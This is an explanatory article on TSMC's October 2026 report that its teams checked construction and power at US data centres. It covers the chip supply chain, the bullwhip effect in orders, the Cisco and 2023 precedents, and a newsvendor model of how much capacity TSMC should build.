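# TSMC's October 2026 check on whether US data centres can use the AI chips on order

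## How does an order for AI chips reach TSMC?

On 15 October 2026 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC told investors that it had sent its own teams to check construction progress and power supply at data centres in the United States. A Chinese transcript of the call, 张's *台积电法说会* (2026), includes the remark. Some coverage, such as ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026), instead described the visits as a check on whether the data centres need so many chips.

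Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. Its customers are chip designers such as Nvidia and Apple. Most AI chips end up in data centres, which are large buildings full of servers. Most of these data centres belong to or serve cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run computing power at great scale and use it or rent it out. TSMC calls the cloud providers its "customers' customers". There is at least one company, and often several, between a data centre and the factory that makes its chips.

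### From the data centre to the wafer

A cloud provider building an AI data centre needs a site, electricity, a building with cooling, and AI accelerators, which are chips built to train or run AI models. It can buy accelerators from a chip designer, such as GPUs from Nvidia, or have its own designed, as Google does with its TPUs. For a custom chip, a specialist such as Broadcom usually helps by turning the design into something a factory can make. Neither Nvidia nor Google owns a chip factory, so both have a foundry make their chips.

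A designer has to choose a manufacturer before finishing a chip, because each design depends on one foundry's process, the long sequence of steps by which it builds transistors on silicon. Names such as 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre are labels for generations of process, not measurements. A smaller number means a newer process that packs in more transistors and needs less power for the same work. The newest processes are called the leading edge. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts at the company's quarterly results conference that a designer needs two to three years of preparation to make full use of an advanced process, and then another one to two years to raise production (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). In July, he repeated a customer's remark that choosing a foundry is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan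 Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips for other companies, but a designer that finds TSMC full would need years to move a design to either of them.

After choosing a process, the designer books wafers. A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, about 30 centimetres across for the most advanced chips. A factory called a fab builds many copies of a chip on it, layer by layer. One wafer holds only several dozen of the largest AI chips. Accelerators, the CPUs that work beside them and the processors in expensive phones all use TSMC's newest processes, so their designers compete for the same machines. In July Wei said that TSMC was working with its customers to allocate wafers among the different kinds of AI data-centre chip to keep their proportions balanced.

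Once a wafer is finished, its chips still have to be cut apart and tested. Most AI chips also need advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of fast memory in one unit. Keeping the connections short reduces the time the processor spends waiting for data. TSMC does much of this packaging itself, mainly with a method it calls CoWoS, and chip designers have to book packaging as well as wafers. According to Wei, packaging was so scarce in July 2026 that it limited the growth of TSMC's customers. He welcomed rivals' packaging because it lets TSMC sell more wafers.

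The memory comes from other companies, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, but TSMC makes part of it too. In April 2026, Wei listed the base dies of high-bandwidth memory, the bottom layer of each stack, among the products that use TSMC's 3-nanometre process (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

Server makers then mount the packaged accelerators on boards with CPUs, network chips and power supplies, and fit the boards into racks. A shortage of cheap parts can delay expensive ones at this stage. Wei said in July that the chips that manage power in AI data centres were in short supply, although fabs make them with decades-old processes. Finally, the accelerators can't run until the racks are in a finished hall with a cooling system and a live connection to the power network.

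### What TSMC can see from its end of the chain

TSMC sees its customers' forecasts, orders and designs, often years before the product exists. In July Wei said this gave TSMC "a very good idea" of their product roadmaps over several years. TSMC knows less about what happens further down the supply chain. Nvidia knows which cloud provider bought an accelerator, and the cloud provider knows whether that accelerator is running in a rack or still in a crate, and how much paying work it does. TSMC learns these things only if somebody tells it or it checks for itself.

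TSMC is far removed from the final use of its chips, as Wei's answers on the January call suggest. Bruce Lu, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, asked how many tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models read and write) and how many gigawatts of data centres lay behind the company's forecast for AI revenue. Wei replied that he had lost track of the tokens, because each new generation of accelerators doubles or triples the performance of the one before. He gave no figure for gigawatts either. The number of chips TSMC sells therefore corresponds only loosely to the amount of AI work done with them.

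Laura Chen of Citigroup asked how TSMC weighs the supply of electricity for data centres. Wei first answered that a cloud provider had told him it started planning its power five to six years earlier, and that TSMC should attend to the shortage of silicon. He added that TSMC was looking at power supplies as well. The cloud provider's account, which he relied on, may well have been true, but a buyer short of chips would want its manufacturer to believe it either way.

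Customers' forecasts can also overstate total demand even when each one is honest. Wei said in July that he believed every customer was telling him the truth, but that all the truths put together were not the truth. For example, Nvidia may expect to fill a future data centre with its GPUs while a rival designer expects to fill the same data centre with a custom chip. TSMC would need twice the wafers to meet both forecasts, although the data centre has room for only one set of chips.

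In January, Wei said that cloud providers were contacting TSMC directly to ask for capacity, although they buy their accelerators from other companies. These requests give TSMC evidence from outside its own customers that demand does not come only from optimistic chip designers. But the cloud providers also want more chips, and their requests are weaker evidence than a data centre with power.

### TSMC's place in the chain

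The supply chain for most advanced accelerators runs through TSMC. Georgia Asian Times' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the world's most cutting-edge chips at over 90 percent. The exact number depends on which chips count as cutting-edge, and TSMC's share of all chips is much smaller, since many everyday chips are made with older processes that plenty of companies can run.

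TSMC's revenue closely follows the AI boom. It was $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the transcript by 张, up about 41 percent in US dollars from the $33.1 billion reported for the same quarter a year earlier (TSMC, 2025). High-performance computing (HPC), TSMC's category for data-centre and personal-computer processors and networking chips, accounted for 68 percent of the latest quarter's revenue.

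| Quarter | Revenue (US$ billion) | HPC share | Smartphone share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 33.7 | 55% | 32% |
| Q1 2026 | 35.9 | 61% | 26% |
| Q2 2026 | 40.2 | 66% | 22% |
| Q3 2026 | 46.7 | 68% | 21% |

Based on each segment's share of total revenue, HPC revenue rose from roughly $18.5 billion to $31.8 billion over these four quarters, an increase about equal to the company's entire growth. Smartphone revenue fell slightly, from about $10.8 billion to $9.8 billion.

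The 68 percent includes more than AI chips. In January TSMC put AI accelerators at a "high-teens" percentage of its 2025 revenue, when HPC made up 58 percent, so accelerators were about a third of the category, or a little less. Some of the other HPC chips also depend on AI data centres. Wei said this of network chips, and by July he was describing new demand for CPUs from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. TSMC's exposure to data-centre construction therefore lies between the accelerator and HPC shares of its revenue, and the published categories do not allow a more exact estimate.

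TSMC's newest processes bring in a large part of its wafer revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, the 3-nanometre process accounted for 33 percent, and the 2-nanometre process, which entered high-volume production only in late 2025, accounted for 8 percent. All processes at 7 nanometres and below, which TSMC calls "advanced technologies", together accounted for 79 percent.

### How long each stage takes

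The companies in this chain work to very different timetables, and TSMC's are the longest. In July Wei said a new process now takes five to seven years to develop, build capacity for and bring to high-volume production. He gave the example of A14, the full generation after 2-nanometre, which TSMC plans to put into volume production in 2028. On that timescale, work on A14 began in the early 2020s, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, so nobody could have planned its capacity around the data centres now under construction.

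Extra capacity for an existing process comes sooner, but still takes years. Wei said in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, meaning to raise its output to the planned level. Construction of TSMC's second fab in Arizona was complete by January 2026, but TSMC expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, about a year and a half later. Installing the machines takes up much of that time.

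As a result, TSMC's spending on fabs does little for customers who want chips today. In January, Wei told analysts that money spent in 2026 would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027, with most of the increase coming in 2028 and 2029. In the meantime, TSMC can get more wafers from its existing fabs by raising their productivity and converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work, and it is doing both. These measures help only a little, and in April Wei expected supply to stay very tight through 2027.

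Making the chip itself is quick by comparison. A leading-edge wafer spends a few months in a fab that is already running, and packaging and testing add some weeks. TSMC's accounts show 82 days of inventory at the end of September 2026, which is a rough guide to production time because it includes wafers still in production.

A large data centre commonly takes one to three years to build, depending on its size and how much of the site is ready. A grid connection, meaning the approval and equipment needed to draw power from the public network, can take longer than the building, and in crowded regions it can take several years. The cloud provider that told Wei it had begun work on power five to six years ahead allowed about as long as a new chip process takes. A company that started later may have its building and chips ready before its electricity.

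These lead times mean that TSMC has to commit to a new fab while the data centre that will use its chips is still a plan, and possibly before the owner has chosen a site. For a data centre due to open at the start of 2030, the chips would have to enter the fab around the middle of 2029. For a new fab to be running at full output by then, TSMC had to start building it between mid-2024 and mid-2026, while work on the data centre need not begin until 2027 or later. Most of the data centres under construction in October 2026 will use chips from nearer-term orders, made in fabs TSMC had already built.

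## What did TSMC say its teams went to check?

C.C. Wei brought up the checks in his prepared remarks on the earnings call of 15 October 2026, while explaining how TSMC decides how much capacity to build. He said TSMC plans capacity with its customers and its customers' customers, and had also sent its own teams to verify how far construction had got at data centres in the United States and the state of their power supply. He said the feedback so far was good and the cloud providers were well prepared. The passage takes up two sentences in 张's transcript.

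Wei was speaking English and the transcript is a Chinese translation, so it is a better guide to what he meant than to his exact words. An English summary of the call, AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, agrees with the transcript on this point, describing TSMC's assessment of US data-centre construction and power as "positive so far". The summary has some mistakes elsewhere (it expands DCE, TSMC's abbreviation for digital consumer electronics, as "Data Center Equipment").

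When an analyst asked Wei about electricity in January, he first cited the word of one cloud provider. *TSMC boosts US investment by US$100B* (Monica Chen, 2026) reports that he said in July that TSMC plans its capacity jointly with its customers' customers. In October he repeated this and added that TSMC's own staff had looked at the data centres.

After mentioning the checks, Wei said that TSMC's internal planning estimates demand both from the top down and from the bottom up. A top-down estimate generally starts from the size of the whole market, while a bottom-up estimate adds together the products that individual customers plan to make. Wei then said that TSMC remained confident in AI as a long-term trend and was expanding as fast as it could to meet the demand it had estimated. He thus presented the checks as a reason to keep building fabs rather than as a sign of doubt.

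### Chip shares were falling that day

Wei was speaking to nervous investors. Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff*, traces the selloff to a post on X the day before that drew attention to the debts of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power. Investors sold shares in CoreWeave's competitors and then in the companies that supply their hardware. On 15 October Samsung and SK Hynix fell by more than 8 percent, and Intel was down 6.6 percent at one point. Chip shares recovered some of their losses after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg that CoreWeave's cost of capital was falling.

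CoreWeave's debts were only one of the worries. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, also lists calls to slow AI development, doubts about whether AI investment would pay, and fear of higher interest rates after a rise in US prices. Higher rates make it more expensive to borrow for data centres. A technology expert quoted by 陳 (2026), in *台積電獲利創新高，股價卻遇逆風？*, said the chief executives of Intel and Broadcom had added to the unease by warning at a bank's forum that money for AI might run short.

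Taiwan's main share index fell 1,655 points that day. Trading in Taipei normally ends half an hour before TSMC's earnings calls begin, so Wei's remarks can't have caused the fall.

TSMC forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion, with a midpoint about 6 percent above analysts' expectations. It also raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from slightly over 40 percent to about 44 percent. Its shares still fell 2 percent. Investors were mostly worried about whether the companies that buy AI chips could keep paying for them, and one good quarter at TSMC couldn't show that they could. TSMC therefore had a motive to stress good news about data centres, although Wei may have prepared his remarks before the sell-off began.

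### The first analyst's question

Laura Chen, the Citigroup analyst who had asked about electricity in January, put the first question in October too. She asked how fast TSMC now expected its AI revenue to grow each year, and how it weighed customers' requests for capacity against what might stop them from using the chips. She mentioned power for data centres, recent funding problems, and shortages of high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging, lasers for network equipment and ABF, an insulating film used in the base of a chip package. She also asked how TSMC would change its plans to reduce the risk of building too much if the supply of chips no longer matched the actual progress of AI.

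TSMC kept its forecast that revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage each year from 2024 to 2029, and said the true figure was likely to be higher, according to AlphaSense. At the forecast rate, this revenue would grow to about nine or ten times its starting level in five years. TSMC also said it saw no sign of demand slowing.

TSMC said it already allows for constraints when it plans capacity. 박 reports that it considers the cloud providers' capital spending, data-centre construction, finances and power supply. ServerNews lists the same four factors and adds that TSMC allows for shortages of advanced packaging and memory. Neither account mentions the lasers or the ABF film. TSMC said that after these allowances, its own estimate of demand was still higher than supply, and that it was working to narrow the gap.

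This is a stronger claim than that customers have ordered more than TSMC can make. Suppose customers want 130 units of chips and TSMC can make 100. If a fifth of the chips ordered would have nowhere to run, real demand is 104, and TSMC can still sell everything it makes. If the share is a quarter, real demand is 97.5, slightly less than TSMC can make. The result depends on how far orders exceed what TSMC can make and how much is allowed for late or unpowered data centres. TSMC gave neither number, so outsiders can't check the claim or tell how much delay TSMC could absorb.

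The accounts differ on 2027. According to 박, TSMC expected supply to be even tighter than in 2026 because customers' demand kept growing. ServerNews writes that TSMC gave no direct answer on whether the wafer shortage would get worse. Both could be right if Wei or his chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, avoided the question at one point in the call and spoke more plainly at another. Tight supply in 2027 would fit what Wei had said in April.

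TSMC seems not to have given a specific answer to Chen's last question. 박, ServerNews and AlphaSense all report that TSMC considers the constraints and still sees more demand than supply. None of them reports a plan in case that estimate is wrong.

### What TSMC left out

Wei's two sentences contain very little detail about the checks, and the accounts of the questions that followed add almost nothing.

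He didn't say how many staff were involved. There may have been only one team, because the Chinese noun in 张's transcript can be singular or plural. His description would fit either two engineers on a short trip or a permanent office of fifty.

He gave no dates either. Some of the work must have happened before 15 October, since there was already feedback to report, and "so far" suggests it was still going on. Repeated visits would be more useful than a single one to a company planning several years ahead, because they would show whether the builders were keeping to their schedule.

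Wei did not name any data centre, state or owner, or say how many sites the teams had covered. This may be the most important gap, because the result depends heavily on who chose the sites. If the cloud providers chose them, the teams probably saw projects that were going well. Checking a random sample, or the sites expected to take the most chips, would provide much better evidence. Wei also spoke of cloud providers as a group, without saying whether he meant only giants such as Microsoft and Amazon or also smaller companies such as CoreWeave, whose finances were worrying investors that week.

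He did not describe the method. To check a power supply, the teams could have inspected the equipment on site, read the contract with the electricity company, or asked the owner. But a signed contract may be for electricity that will not arrive for years, and an owner who wants more chips has a reason to sound confident. It is unclear from the word "feedback" whether the good news was the judgement of TSMC's staff or what the cloud providers had told them.

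TSMC gave no findings beyond its general verdict. Wei didn't say what share of sites were on schedule, how many gigawatts of capacity had a working grid connection, or what a cloud provider had to show to count as well prepared. Companies often keep such details private, and these would involve the plans of TSMC's most important buyers. But without them, we know only that TSMC looked and says it was satisfied, not how many US data centres will be ready on time.

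### How the press reported the checks

Much of the coverage left out the checks. 东方财富网's *台积电：预计Q4需求持续强劲 AI智能体的CPU需求远超目前供应能力* (2026), a list of the main points of the call, doesn't mention them, and neither does the summary that 张 placed above the transcript. 东方财富网 and 张 evidently found the news about data centres less interesting than TSMC's forecasts and its plans for new fabs.

ServerNews, a Russian news site about servers and data centres, wrote in its headline that TSMC was sending "scouts" to the United States to assess whether the data centres really needed so many chips. But the article itself begins by saying that the specialists were to assess the progress of construction and the availability of electricity. Most of the other problems it mentions also concern construction or electricity. For example, it cites a June report that builders had started only half of the US data centres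 due to open in 2026. The article does not say that TSMC's teams were studying how much the data centres would use their chips.

ServerNews may have changed the meaning when it wrote its headline. It credits the story to The Register, a British technology site, and the linked article's web address contains the words "check whether americas datacenters can deliver". That wording is close to what Wei described, but whether a data centre can deliver is a different question from whether it needs so many chips.

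ServerNews also left out Wei's statement that the feedback was good and the cloud providers were well prepared. Its headline describes the teams as being on their way. A reader would think that TSMC had become suspicious of its orders and was about to investigate them. 박's headline about the same call gives almost the opposite impression, that TSMC rejects worries about AI investment and sees no sign of a slowdown. It is closer to TSMC's position, though it too relies on what the company said.

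Wei also said that TSMC was being cautious in its business planning for 2027. In the transcript, he attributes this to higher component prices and an uncertain economy, which were hurting consumer products and other price-sensitive markets. He went straight on to say that demand for TSMC's advanced processes was extremely strong. 东方财富网 placed the remark about caution under capital spending, where it is easy to misread as doubt about building more fabs.

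### Readiness and need

TSMC's teams went to check whether data centres were ready for their chips, meaning that they had finished halls, working cooling and enough electricity. The ServerNews headline is about whether the data centres need the chips, which depends on whether people have enough work for them and, in the long run, whether somebody will pay enough for that work to cover the cost.

A data centre can have a finished, powered building or strong demand for its computing power without having both. A cloud provider might finish a building on time and connect it to the grid, then find that customers want only half of its computing power. A visitor would see a well-run site and report no problems. Another provider might have a long queue of paying customers but have to wait two years for a transformer. The visitor would report a serious problem there, even though the need for chips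 was strong.

The number of chips that will do useful work is the number a company can power or the number it has work for, whichever is smaller. Suppose a company buys 100,000 accelerators. If it has work for them all but power for only 60,000, the other 40,000 will sit in boxes. If it has power for them all but work for only 60,000, the other 40,000 will be mostly idle. Both cases are bad for TSMC in the end, because a company with idle chips is likely to order fewer next time. More power stations and transformers would help only in the first case.

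Readiness is some evidence of need. Companies do not normally spend billions of dollars on a building and a grid connection unless they expect to use them, so a site going up quickly shows its owner is confident. But the owner made most of those decisions a year or more earlier, and may have been too optimistic. Investors had much the same fear in mid-October, when they worried more that CoreWeave had borrowed too much to fill its buildings than that it could not put them up.

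To check whether the chips were needed, TSMC's staff would have had to ask how busy existing accelerators are, how much computing power customers have agreed to rent, and what they pay for it. Even a thorough report on construction and power would not answer these questions. The staff may have asked them, but Wei did not say so.

### The team in Texas was doing another job

Later in the call, Wei told analysts that another team had gone to Texas to make a full assessment. He said TSMC had recently begun to look at expanding in the United States outside Arizona, and that Texas was one of the possibilities. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) is mainly about these remarks.

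The team was looking for places where TSMC could make chips. *台積電法說》合作Terafab有譜？* (黃, 2026) reports that TSMC began the search because most of its large US customers kept asking for more capacity and the US government was offering help. As of 15 October, TSMC had made no formal decision to invest. It was also discussing Terafab, a chip factory planned by Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX, and insisted on operating any resulting factory itself.

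| | Site-check teams | Texas team |
|---|---|---|
| Place | US data centres; Wei named no state | Texas |
| What they were assessing | Construction and power at data centres that will use the chips | Whether TSMC could expand its own production there |
| When Wei mentioned them | Prepared remarks | Answers to analysts |
| Position on 15 October | Good feedback so far | Still assessing; no decision to invest |

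A good site for a fab in Texas would not show that any data centre was on schedule. The chips made there could go to data centres anywhere in the world. The two jobs are easy to confuse because both involve TSMC staff inspecting places in the United States, and both involve electricity, which a fab uses a lot of. Texas also has many large data centres.

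## Why would a chipmaker inspect its customers' customers?

It matters to TSMC whether its chips go into a working data centre or a warehouse, even though customers pay for them either way. On TSMC's July call, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked how the company allowed for late data centres and limited power. Wei answered that TSMC was checking the progress of AI data centres, including the buildings, locations, demand and racks, to make sure its chips would not end up in inventory.

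Chips in storage reduce later orders. Suppose data centres can install 100 units of chips each quarter, but cloud providers expect more buildings to be ready and buy 130. After a year they have 120 units in storage. If they use up this stock over the following year, they need to buy only 70 units a quarter. TSMC's sales fall by almost half, although data centres installed 100 units in every quarter. During the first year TSMC would have seen only strong orders, and might have responded by starting new fabs that would open after orders had fallen.

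### How orders mislead a supplier

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) defines the bullwhip effect as the tendency of orders to a supplier to vary more than the buyer's own sales. The variation grows at each step up the chain. In one example, babies use nappies at a steady rate, but Procter & Gamble found that its distributors' orders swung much more than sales to parents could explain.

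Earlier research had put much of the blame for swings in orders on bad decisions. In the "beer game", a classroom exercise about running a chain of shops, wholesalers and breweries, players tend to forget the beer they have already ordered and order more. Lee and colleagues showed mathematically that buyers who make no mistakes can cause the same swings. TSMC can therefore receive misleading orders even from honest, competent customers.

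They identified four causes: buyers updating their forecasts, buyers ordering in batches, price changes, and shortages. Forecast updates and shortages are the most relevant to AI chips.

A buyer who sees sales rise usually expects higher sales in future, so it orders enough to replace what it has sold, plus some extra stock. If half of any rise or fall in demand carries over into the next period, then by the paper's formula, the variance of orders (a measure of how widely they swing) is 1.75 times the variance of sales, even if the supplier delivers at once. This ratio rises with delivery time, up to a limit of three. AI chips take months to make and package, so buyers have to forecast well ahead.

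Shortages cause what the researchers call a rationing game. Suppose three buyers need 100 units each but expect to receive half of what they order, so each orders 200. The supplier receives orders for 600 units, although the buyers need only 300. If it builds capacity for 600, each buyer will cancel the rest of its order after receiving 100 units, and half the capacity will be idle.

Exaggerating doesn't help the buyers as a group. Suppose three buyers order from a supplier that can make only 150 units and shares them out in proportion to orders. Each buyer gets 50 units whether they all order 100 or all order 200. But if one orders 100 while the other two order 200, the honest buyer gets 30 and the others get 60 each. So each buyer has a reason to exaggerate if it expects the others to. Lee and colleagues conclude that orders placed in these conditions have "little or even negative" value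 as information, and warn manufacturers to be careful when using them to plan capacity.

Double ordering means ordering more than you need, or from several suppliers, because you expect a shortage. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), a companion article for managers by the same researchers, describes how computer makers did this with memory chips in the 1980s. They placed the same order with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first, and cancelled the others. Hewlett-Packard had a similar problem when it rationed its LaserJet III printer. Its managers couldn't tell which orders were real, and many resellers cancelled when the rationing ended. The extra stock and unnecessary capacity cost the company millions of dollars.

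### Cisco in 2001 and TSMC in 2023

A much more expensive case was Cisco, which makes equipment that directs internet traffic. In 2000, telephone companies and internet start-ups were building networks quickly, and some parts were scarce. Many customers ordered more equipment than they needed, or ordered it from several suppliers. Cisco took the orders as a sign of demand and committed to buying large amounts of parts in advance, but then many of its customers ran out of money.

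Cisco's sales fell from $6.75 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2001 to $4.73 billion in the next, a drop of 30 percent. The company wrote off about $2.25 billion of excess inventory, nearly half of that quarter's sales, and announced about 8,500 job cuts. Cisco's famous information systems let managers see new orders every day, but could not show which orders were duplicates or which customers would soon be unable to pay.

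TSMC went through a milder version of this. Carmakers cancelled chip orders in spring 2020 because they expected the pandemic to hurt sales, while people working from home bought more computers. By the time carmakers wanted to order again, the fabs were full. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage cost carmakers $210 billion in lost revenue in 2021.

Many companies responded by building up stocks. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told Time magazine in October 2021 that more chips were going into factories than were coming out in products. He had his staff compare different kinds of data to work out which customers really needed chips and which were stockpiling, five years before TSMC sent teams to US data centres.

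This did not protect TSMC from the slump that followed. Sales of phones and personal computers fell in 2022, and TSMC's customers began to use up their stocks of chips instead of ordering more. In October 2022 TSMC cut its planned capital spending for the year from at least $40 billion to about $36 billion. Wei said TSMC's 7-nanometre and 6-nanometre capacity would be less busy than in the previous three years. He blamed weak demand for phones and computers and delays to customers' products, and expected business to pick up in the second half of 2023.

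At the start of 2023, TSMC forecast slight growth for the year, but its revenue fell 8.7 percent in US dollars, to $69.3 billion. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, dropped from 62.2 percent in the last quarter of 2022 to 53 percent a year later. Idle capacity and the cost of starting up the 3-nanometre process both contributed to the drop.

TSMC recovered quickly, and its revenue rose by about 30 percent in 2024, helped by demand for AI chips. Cisco's annual sales did not pass their 2001 level until its 2005 financial year. Both companies had relied on exaggerated orders, but the damage depended heavily on how soon real demand caught up.

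### Could TSMC's AI orders be exaggerated?

Chip designers are unlikely to order the same chip from two foundries and cancel one order later, so TSMC is less exposed to this kind of double ordering than the memory-chip makers of the 1980s were. Computer makers could replace one company's memory chips with another's, but a designer can't simply move an accelerator designed for TSMC's process to Samsung or Intel. In July, Wei said that it takes about five years to choose a foundry's technology, learn to use it, and reach full production.

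Duplication can still happen one step down the supply chain, when several chip designers each plan to fill the same data centre. Duplicate orders for memory chips went to different suppliers, but these can all go to TSMC.

This may be the best argument for looking at the data centres themselves. TSMC can find the duplicates by counting the halls, because each hall's space and power are limited no matter how many designers hope to fill it. Questioning each designer more closely can't reveal the duplicates, because each has a reasonable forecast.

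Customers may also exaggerate their needs to keep their place in the queue. This would work if TSMC shared out scarce wafers in proportion to customers' orders, as the supplier in the rationing game does. TSMC has not published its rules, but Wei's July remark about keeping the different kinds of chip in balance suggests that it uses its own judgement. Lee and colleagues mention that General Motors shared out scarce cars according to dealers' past sales rather than their orders, which gave dealers less reason to exaggerate.

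The rationing game also lasts only one round, whereas TSMC's largest customers will need it for many years, and one that demanded far too many wafers could lose TSMC's trust. But the exaggeration may start with the cloud providers. If they order too many accelerators, the chip designer may unknowingly pass the extra orders on to TSMC. Lee and colleagues describe the same effect in a chain of retailers, wholesalers and a manufacturer.

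The public evidence could reflect either a fast-growing need for chips or customers' fear of missing out. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports that Wei said in October that the gap between demand and supply was still large and that customers kept raising their requests. Wei could not tell whether the gap would grow or shrink.

On the July call, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said he thought analysts were assuming that demand for 3-nanometre and newer processes was 30 to 50 percent more than TSMC could supply. Wei gave no number, but called it "a very big gap". If the gap were 50 percent, a third of the demand would have to be unreal before TSMC had spare capacity.

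Lee and colleagues advise suppliers to get data on sales to the final user and on buyers' stocks. Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Apple required this data in their contracts with resellers. The closest equivalent for TSMC would be the number of accelerators running in data centres and the number still in storage. Visits to check construction and power can show how many chips could run in the halls that are ready, but a team that sees only the building site may miss chips stored elsewhere.

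### How much should TSMC build?

TSMC has to start building fabs years before it knows what demand will be. In January, Wei told analysts on TSMC's call that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that investing $52 billion to $56 billion carelessly would be a "big disaster". But building too little capacity also costs money.

Economists study this kind of choice with the newsvendor model. A newspaper seller has to decide in the morning how many papers to buy. Too few means lost sales, and too many means unsold papers that are worthless the next day. The seller should stock up to the point where

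chance that demand is covered = Cu / (Cu + Co)

Cu is the profit lost on each unit the seller is short, and Co is the cost of each unit left over. One more unit earns Cu if somebody wants it and loses Co if nobody does, so buying another is worthwhile as long as the expected gain exceeds the expected loss.

Suppose a unit of chips sells for 100 and costs 34 to make. This is close to the 66.4 percent gross margin that 张's transcript gives for TSMC in the third quarter of 2026. Cu is then 66 and Co is 34, so TSMC should build enough to cover demand in 66 percent of cases. Suppose also that demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, so that it falls between 80 and 120 about two-thirds of the time. The best capacity is then about 108 units, slightly more than expected demand, because a lost sale costs TSMC almost twice as much as an idle unit.

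Now suppose inspecting data centres halves the standard deviation to 10, while expected demand stays at 100. The best capacity falls to about 104 units, because TSMC needs less spare capacity to guard against missed sales. Expected profit rises by about 6 percent.

| | Before inspection | After inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Expected demand | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 20 | 10 |
| Best capacity | 108 | 104 |
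| Expected profit | 5,867 | 6,234 |

With perfect knowledge of demand, TSMC would earn 6,600 on average. Uncertainty costs it 733 before the inspection and 366 afterwards.

A real inspection would probably also change the expected demand. If the teams found many half-finished halls, TSMC might lower its estimate to 85 units and build about 89. If more halls were ready than it had assumed, it might raise the estimate to 115 and build about 119. An inspection could therefore lead TSMC to build more. Wei suggested this in October when he mentioned the good feedback while explaining TSMC's expansion.

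A few site visits are unlikely to halve the uncertainty, because much of it concerns how many people will pay to use AI chips, and engineers can't learn that by inspecting a finished building. But the visits would be worth making even if they removed very little of the uncertainty. In the example, reducing the standard deviation from 20 to 19 raises expected profit by about 0.6 percent. TSMC's gross profit in the third quarter was about $31 billion, so the same percentage would be worth roughly $190 million a quarter, far more than the cost of sending engineers to look at data centres.

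### A fab lasts longer than a newspaper

The newsvendor model covers only one period, but a fab can run for decades, so capacity that is idle this year may be useful next year. If TSMC builds 8 percent too much and demand grows by 25 percent a year, the rate TSMC projected in January for its revenue, demand will catch up in about four months. Growing demand therefore makes overbuilding less risky, which helps explain why TSMC's idle capacity in 2023 did no lasting damage.

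If demand stays low for years, the cost is much higher. *TSMC eyes a multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that each fab on a possible Texas campus would cost at least $20 billion. Spread over five years, that is at least $4 billion a year for each fab, whether or not the fab is used. Meanwhile, customers who want the best chips move to newer processes. TSMC could limit the loss by finishing a building but waiting to install the machines, which usually cost more than the building.

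TSMC is also making many of these decisions at once. *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压* (张) reports that TSMC was building or equipping about 20 fabs in October 2026, compared with its usual four or five. North American customers provided 79 percent of its revenue. If the forecast for US data centres is badly wrong, many of these fabs will be short of work at the same time, and the others are unlikely to make up the shortfall.

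The newsvendor rule doesn't account for this danger. It finds the capacity with the highest average profit, even if one possible outcome is a loss large enough to threaten the company. A cautious manager might accept a lower average profit to avoid that loss, and would build fewer than 108 units in the example. The rule also assumes that a customer who can't buy a chip today will come back later. If the customer might leave for good, a shortage costs more than 66 a unit, and TSMC should build more.

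### What TSMC loses by building too little

At its third-quarter gross margin, TSMC gives up about $660 million of gross profit for every $1 billion of chips it could have sold but lacked the capacity to make. Higher prices may recover part of this, since customers will pay more for scarce chips. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that people in the supply chain noticed that TSMC was more open about its bargaining power on the October call.

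Wei says TSMC doesn't take full advantage of this. In July he joked that he was jealous of a memory maker's 86 percent gross margin, but said TSMC would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive it. If TSMC holds its prices down, it gains less from a shortage and has more reason to end it.

The larger risk is that customers will help TSMC's rivals catch up. In January, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked about reports that Nvidia and Apple might work with Intel's foundry business. He raised the subject again in July, pointing out that Samsung was making huge profits from memory and that Intel had US government support. Wei called Intel a "formidable competitor" in January, but said TSMC was not afraid of it. He argued that money can't replace years of work on technology and manufacturing, or customers' trust.

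Changing foundries takes five years, which protects TSMC for now but also makes it hard to win a customer back. A designer that can't get enough wafers in 2026 and starts working with Intel might not move much production there until about 2031, so TSMC's sales would change little before then. By that point, the designer would have spent five years learning Intel's process and would have little reason to spend another five returning to TSMC.

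Intel already has an opening in advanced packaging, where TSMC is short of capacity. In July, analysts asked about EMIB-T, Intel's alternative to TSMC's packaging methods. Haas Liu of Bank of America asked whether a customer that used Intel for packaging would later buy wafers from it too. Wei replied that the two businesses were different. If packaging led naturally to making wafers, he said, ASE, a large packaging company, would already be a competitor. But Intel, unlike ASE, also makes wafers, so the comparison doesn't fully answer Liu's question.

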